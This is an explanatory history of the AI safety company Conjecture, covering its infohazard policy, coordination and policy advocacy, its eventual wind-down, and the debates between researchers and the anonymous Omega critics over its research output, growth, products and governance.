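Conjecture's first attempt at coordination was its infohazard policy of July 2022. An infohazard is information whose spread could cause harm, and Conjecture was mainly worried about findings that could bring powerful AI closer. For example, an interpretability team might discover why one design learns faster than another. If that finding spread, others could use it to train stronger models. The policy bound all employees and sorted projects and ideas into three classes: secret (for named individuals only), private (for a defined group) and public.

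Conjecture published its infohazard policy because people in the field often discussed the subject, but few had turned the discussion into rules an organisation could follow. Leahy and colleagues hoped others would copy the policy, but after four months they knew of only one organisation that had adopted anything similar, and it had done so privately.

They did not explain why, but the incentives were poor. A researcher who keeps a finding secret gets no credit or criticism for it, and a small organisation that does the same has less to show funders and recruits. Large companies already kept commercial secrets and had little reason to let outsiders hold them to a stricter standard. The benefit also depended on who joined, because if only safety researchers kept quiet, the companies building the strongest models would carry on much as before.

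By November 2022 Leahy and his colleagues had nonetheless become more hopeful about coordination. Other alignment laboratories had been more eager to cooperate than they expected, and they had found alignment researchers honest and willing to change their minds. Many machine-learning experts had never heard a strong technical case for worrying about alignment. Leahy and his colleagues thought that public debates might change research agendas and repeated conversations might win over some of these experts.

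The debates began soon afterwards. On 11 December 2022, Alfour used Slack to discuss the main disagreements about alignment with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, who had helped develop RLHF. The discussion was one of a series that Conjecture held with people from other organisations. Conjecture didn't post the transcript on its site until February 2024. By then the company had long since committed itself to cognitive emulation, so readers' comments could hardly influence that choice.

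Meanwhile, Leahy was addressing a much wider public. In a February 2023 post, the company said that humanity was in the "end-game" for AGI and losing. In March Leahy signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which two anonymous authors published that year, describes Leahy's extensive outreach to British policymakers and to capabilities researchers at other companies, and his many interviews. In July Conjecture offered advice to the British government's new Foundation Models Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend on AI safety.

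In October 2023 Conjecture posted a proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. The countries that signed up would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal addresses a weakness of voluntary restraint, under which a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't. But it requires governments to detect and stop secret projects, and to trust one institution with a great deal of power. Countries outside the agreement would also have a strong reason to go ahead with their own development.

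Leahy had also lost some of his faith in the field. That same month he and Alfour wrote that too many people they had spoken to, including members of the AI safety community, privately wanted AGI development to stop but publicly argued for weaker measures that seemed more achievable. The two called this lying, though the people doing it might reasonably call it negotiation. The retrospective, by contrast, had praised colleagues for always acting in good faith.

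### The end of the project

In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective on his personal newsletter that the Conjecture project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had advised that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. The two organisations already had close ties. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, had worked on policy at Conjecture, and in 2024 he co-wrote *The Compendium*, a long argument against the race to AGI, with Leahy, Alfour, Scammell and Shimi. ControlAI also lists Shimi, who had run Refine, as a policy researcher.

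ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. It declines to support measures that do not address the risk of extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, a profile of its new director, also lists briefings for the governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the first American bill to propose such a ban. The briefings show that lawmakers are willing to listen, but by the standard Leahy and his co-authors set in 2022, they count as progress only if they slow the development of capabilities.

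Conjecture remained a legal entity after much of its original plan had ended. In January 2026 Endole still listed it as an active company, with Leahy as its only director. His announcement did not by itself dissolve the company, because a British company exists until it is struck off the register or a liquidator winds it up.

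## How other researchers responded

Readers responded kindly to the retrospective. On LessWrong, a larger discussion site that carries the same posts as the Alignment Forum, it received 180 points from 110 votes but only nine comments. Five of those comments also appear on the Alignment Forum, and none of the five disputed the retrospective's main conclusion.

Ben Pace, who helped to run LessWrong, thanked Leahy and colleagues for distinguishing between work they liked and progress on alignment. He rated the result better than about 88% of the outcomes he had thought likely. When the team visited him in California, he had mainly advised them to publish their ideas so that others could evaluate them, and he was glad they had.

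Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that none of Conjecture's work had yet reached the core difficulty of alignment. He was most enthusiastic about faster publication. He thought he could spend a day on any of many small questions in mechanistic interpretability and find something worth a rough blog post, though he admitted that he mostly put off writing such posts. Academics have a reason to hold back partial results, because their work is harder to publish if a rival publishes first. Nanda thought people at an organisation like Conjecture could share early results more freely, because most of them were not planning academic careers.

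Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, was less sure that speed would help. He wrote that the people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have done so by staring at the problem for long periods, and he asked how the team chose what to work on in a two-week sprint. Sprints suit questions that a quick experiment can answer, such as whether a sparse autoencoder recovers known features from artificial data, but it is much harder to design a two-week experiment on what goals a superhuman system should have.

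Another reader on LessWrong asked for examples of work that had reached the hard core of alignment. Nanda's agreement with the verdict is hard to interpret without such examples, because every other organisation might also have failed to reach the hard core.

### Frankness and cooperation

Pace most harshly criticised Conjecture's attempts to coordinate with other organisations, which seemed misguided and harmful from the little he had seen. His impression was that the company wanted everyone to be friends and to feel sure that nobody would accuse them of deceiving themselves or of possibly ending civilisation. He favoured respectful cooperation, but only if people could still make such accusations when they believed them.

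He reasoned that silence can do more harm than any agreement could make up for. Suppose a few people know that a company is doing something very dangerous, and they keep quiet so that it will go on cooperating with them. If nobody else can speak up, the danger stays hidden and any remaining hope of responding to it is probably lost.

Nanda could not comment on Conjecture's own efforts, but he disagreed with the principle. Many people do things he considers misguided or even extremely dangerous, for reasons that make sense from their point of view. He argued that telling them so bluntly can end the conversation and prevent a deal that both sides would consider an improvement. He gave the example of Leah Garcés, an animal-welfare campaigner who worked with chicken farmers to reduce factory farming and who, he imagined, was not always frank with them. He accepted that people can cooperate so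 eagerly that they lose track of what they believe, but he thought they could hold clear beliefs without voicing all of them.

The passage Nanda quoted ended with the claim that the truth was not to be traded away "however costly it may be". Pace later narrowed this to people who suspect that they alone can speak, which removes much of the disagreement. Garcés could be tactful with farmers because other campaigners were condemning factory farms in public, but a researcher with inside knowledge of an AI company might have nobody else to speak out. Nanda and Pace would still differ over how often people are in that position, and it is easy to assume wrongly that somebody else will speak up. Leahy and Alfour had moved well towards Pace's side by October 2023, when they accused people in the field of lying about how much they wanted AGI development to stop.

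### The Omega critique

The most detailed criticism came seven months after the retrospective. On 12 June 2023, two people writing as Omega published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, as part of a series on safety organisations with more than $10 million in funding. One was a technical AI safety researcher with over four years' experience, and the other had no technical background. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing the piece would be professionally unwise.

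Omega first wrote that all of Conjecture's public research combined would at best reach the level of a workshop paper, a shorter and often preliminary paper presented alongside a main conference. A few days later, after many objections, the critics revised their piece to say that the research would not reach that level. They complained that the company published isolated observations without building on them or testing them in other settings, and that its posts did not make clear how confident the authors were. They also thought the evidence often looked cherry-picked.

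They preferred two pieces of work by Redwood Research, a safety organisation with similar funding that had also hired mostly people new to machine-learning research. The first traced how GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the key to", where the next word should be "Anna". The second was a method for testing an explanation of a network's behaviour. Researchers replace activations in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then check whether the behaviour persists.

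Leahy and colleagues at Conjecture thought that they had "overinvested in legibility and polish", while critics found many of the posts hard to understand and evaluate. Both could be right, since months of feedback can improve a post's prose and diagrams without making its claims easier to test. The critics' complaint fits *Simulators* better than the polytope paper, which did test explicit predictions. The critics thought that most researchers working on language models already had ideas similar to those in *Simulators*, and that its bolder claims had no rigorous support. They also attributed to it the claim that a model playing a superintelligent character would simply be superintelligent, but one commenter replied that the post contains no such claim.

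Conjecture had decided to publish sooner and accept more mistakes, while the critics wanted internal peer review, testable theories and at least one paper good enough for a conference. The history of sparse autoencoders suggests that a field can use both approaches, publishing rough reports first and testing them more carefully afterwards.

One commenter, who had worked with some of Conjecture's founders in the early days of EleutherAI and considered Leahy a friend, wrote that only a few of the company's posts had reached the quality and novelty he expected. He counted the polytope paper among them but not *Simulators*, because he thought a year of extra work had failed to make an older idea technically solid. Another commenter called *Simulators* the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022.

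The critics also thought Conjecture had grown too fast. It had raised about $10 million in 2022 and hired at least 22 staff before it produced any results they considered promising. A start-up usually stays small until it finds a product that people want, because a large team is harder to redirect and its members become attached to their projects. The critics thought staying small mattered even more in alignment research, where it is harder to tell whether a direction is working. They advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff until it had a direction that other researchers were also excited about.

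This was reasonable advice for a company that had just changed its research agenda and lost several researchers. One reader replied that Conjecture needed many engineers if it wanted to keep its models only slightly behind the best ones. That explains why it hired engineers, but it doesn't show that the research justified a larger team.

### Products and control

Pace had already objected to Conjecture selling products in November 2022. He wrote that it sounded "potentially like the beginning of the end", though he was not sure. He did not want anyone to add to the excitement about AI or show how profitable it could be. He also thought a company might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and might lose its focus on alignment in that time. He could accept a product that was not marketed as machine learning and served a small market that Conjecture could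 have to itself. He said he did not know what he would do in the company's place if rich donors would not fund it.

Verbalize, Conjecture's transcription tool, met about half of these conditions. It was unlikely to set off a rush of investment in AI, but several companies already sold transcription services, so Conjecture could expect competition.

The critics said a more original product could also cause trouble, because a competitor could copy it and run the copy on a stronger model rented from a company such as OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train a comparable model, which would add to the race, or rent one too, which would help fund it. Its promise not to go beyond the state of the art would have allowed either course. The critics asked the company for a plan to satisfy both its investors and people who cared about safety, and doubted that it had one.

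According to the critics, investors owned about a third of Conjecture, but nobody could overrule the founders, who held most of the votes. The critics suggested "springing governance", under which a trigger, such as a very high valuation or signs that AGI was close, would pass the founders' votes to an outside board, while the founders kept their financial stake. They thought OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, had better structures than an ordinary company. That comparison looked weaker five months later, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. An outside board may have little power if the staff and investors side with the chief executive.

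The infohazard policy raised a related problem by making Leahy the only person with access to every secret and private project. Employees might not know that some of the company's work existed, and so could not object to it. The critics pointed out that employees have sometimes held technology companies to account. Google gave up a military project after its staff protested, and some of the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic did so partly over safety concerns.

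They also doubted that the policy would last, since Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it and Leahy had changed his mind about openness before. In 2019 he planned to release his own version of GPT-2, but others persuaded him to wait. In 2021 he argued for releasing large models, and a year later his company had one of the most restrictive policies in the industry. But he may equally have become more cautious as models became more powerful. A commenter who disagreed with the critique thought that having such a policy at all put Conjecture well ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

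The critics thought Conjecture's support for training programmes did good overall, but they worried that people hoping for a place on MATS or ARENA might hesitate to criticise the company. They recommended that both programmes find a more neutral sponsor.

### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's leaders read a draft of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, and the critics published their response in full. The leaders called the draft a "hit piece", whether intentional or not, and declined to answer it point by point. They asked the critics to rewrite it as questions and answers, or at least to make it more balanced. They agreed that the company's research output had been weak, but said they had already written about this publicly and that the critics had ignored the company's current direction.

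The retrospective shows that Conjecture was not hiding its failures, but a funder would probably take the admission as a reason to agree with the critics about the research. The complaint about the company's current direction is even weaker, because Conjecture kept many details of cognitive emulation secret. Readers had asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind the proposal, but the critics reported that the company had not answered.

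The two sides also disagreed about where the material had come from. Conjecture said that most of it was from private discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 people who advised on its grants. The critics answered that more than 90 percent of the piece was based on public information and their own impressions, but they removed one reference to a private conversation and some figures on the company's growth plans. They also alleged, citing sources they could not name, that Leahy and Conjecture had misrepresented themselves to funders and government officials. Conjecture replied that it could not respond substantively because of how the critics had obscured the details of private conversations.

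Conjecture argued more broadly that its critics had chosen the wrong target. It wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to build superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it, and that anyone worried about a race should oppose those companies and push for a ban. It found it strange that the critics recommended working at those companies over Conjecture, when none of the companies' leaders had signed the open letter calling for a pause. It also suspected that people in California who disagreed with its strategy were turning the disagreement into attacks on its reputation.

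The critics replied that other companies' faults did not remove their concerns about Conjecture. They had recommended only the alignment teams at those companies, and had already written that Conjecture contributed far less to the AI race than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Their reply is right about the quality of Conjecture's research. The comparison matters more for someone choosing between jobs, because a safety researcher at a leading laboratory may also help it build and sell stronger models.

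### Judging research that usually fails

Marius Hobbhahn gave the fullest defence of the company, writing that he had no stake in defending Conjecture and had questions about cognitive emulation himself. He had just founded Apollo Research, and all three people who wrote the sparse autoencoder report had joined it, although Millidge soon left on good terms. Hobbhahn was therefore praising his new colleagues' work when he defended that report, but they had already left Conjecture, so he had less reason to protect the company.

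Hobbhahn objected to judging hits-based research, which accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes, by its early output. A team doing such research will normally have little to show until it has a hit. He argued that if funders and critics punish teams for that, researchers will choose small, safe projects and the field will become like ordinary academia. He preferred to judge the process, especially how a team reacts to its first failures. He thought Conjecture had done reasonably well by that test, because it had admitted that the polytope project was too slow and had moved to short sprints with preliminary reports. He also thought it was unfair to hold those reports to the standard of conference papers, which they were not meant to be.

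He also rated the output more highly than the critics did. He wrote that *Simulators* had made a huge difference to many people, and that he knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of the sparse autoencoder report and the post on the weights of GPT models. He conceded that Redwood's testing method had been more influential, but noted that it had taken more than about three people working for two weeks.

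Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was not convinced. He asked how funders could make decisions without looking at results, and whether they would have to fund anyone who claimed to be doing hits-based research. He argued that a defender of Conjecture should give specific reasons to expect a hit from this team. The critics added that $10 million and some twenty people was a lot to support on speculation alone. They contrasted the company with the Alignment Research Center, whose theory team had three members and whose leader, Paul Christiano, had produced important results before he founded it. Hobbhahn answered that only about eight people at Conjecture had worked on its public research, so the difference in size was smaller than it looked.

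The critics also insisted on counting the sprints that produced nothing useful. A two-week sprint by three people takes six person-weeks. If only one such sprint in 20 produces a useful result, each useful result takes 120 person-weeks, or about nine months of work for the same three people. That could still be worthwhile if the result is important enough, so the answer depends on how often Conjecture's sprints succeeded and how valuable the successes were. Neither side had good figures for this.

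Hobbhahn's opinion of the output looks better since the sparse autoencoder report. The two larger projects that applied the method to language models appeared after this exchange, so the critics could not have considered them. But these projects do little to support funding Conjecture in June 2023. Anyone who judges a team by its process must also consider whether the people who carried it out are still there, and most had left by then. The company was also asking outsiders to trust a new agenda that it had not fully explained.

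Shah did persuade Hobbhahn that a warning should not have to meet a higher standard than a recommendation. Hobbhahn had argued that advising people against working at Conjecture required very strong evidence. Shah pointed out that nobody would object if someone publicly recommended the company with no evidence beyond calling it a great place doing great work. Hobbhahn still disliked the wording and thought that both warnings and recommendations should come with conditions, since someone who believed in cognitive emulation might well be right to join.

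Meanwhile, the critics had softened their advice against working at Conjecture. By 16 June they were recommending most other safety organisations above it, and had added a description of the few people it might suit. The non-technical author, writing as Omega, reflected that the reception had been much more hostile than expected, and was sad that Conjecture had not engaged more. The draft's reviewers had known far more about the background than the commenters did. Omega planned to examine Anthropic next, but a reader later wrote that they were sorry the series had not continued.
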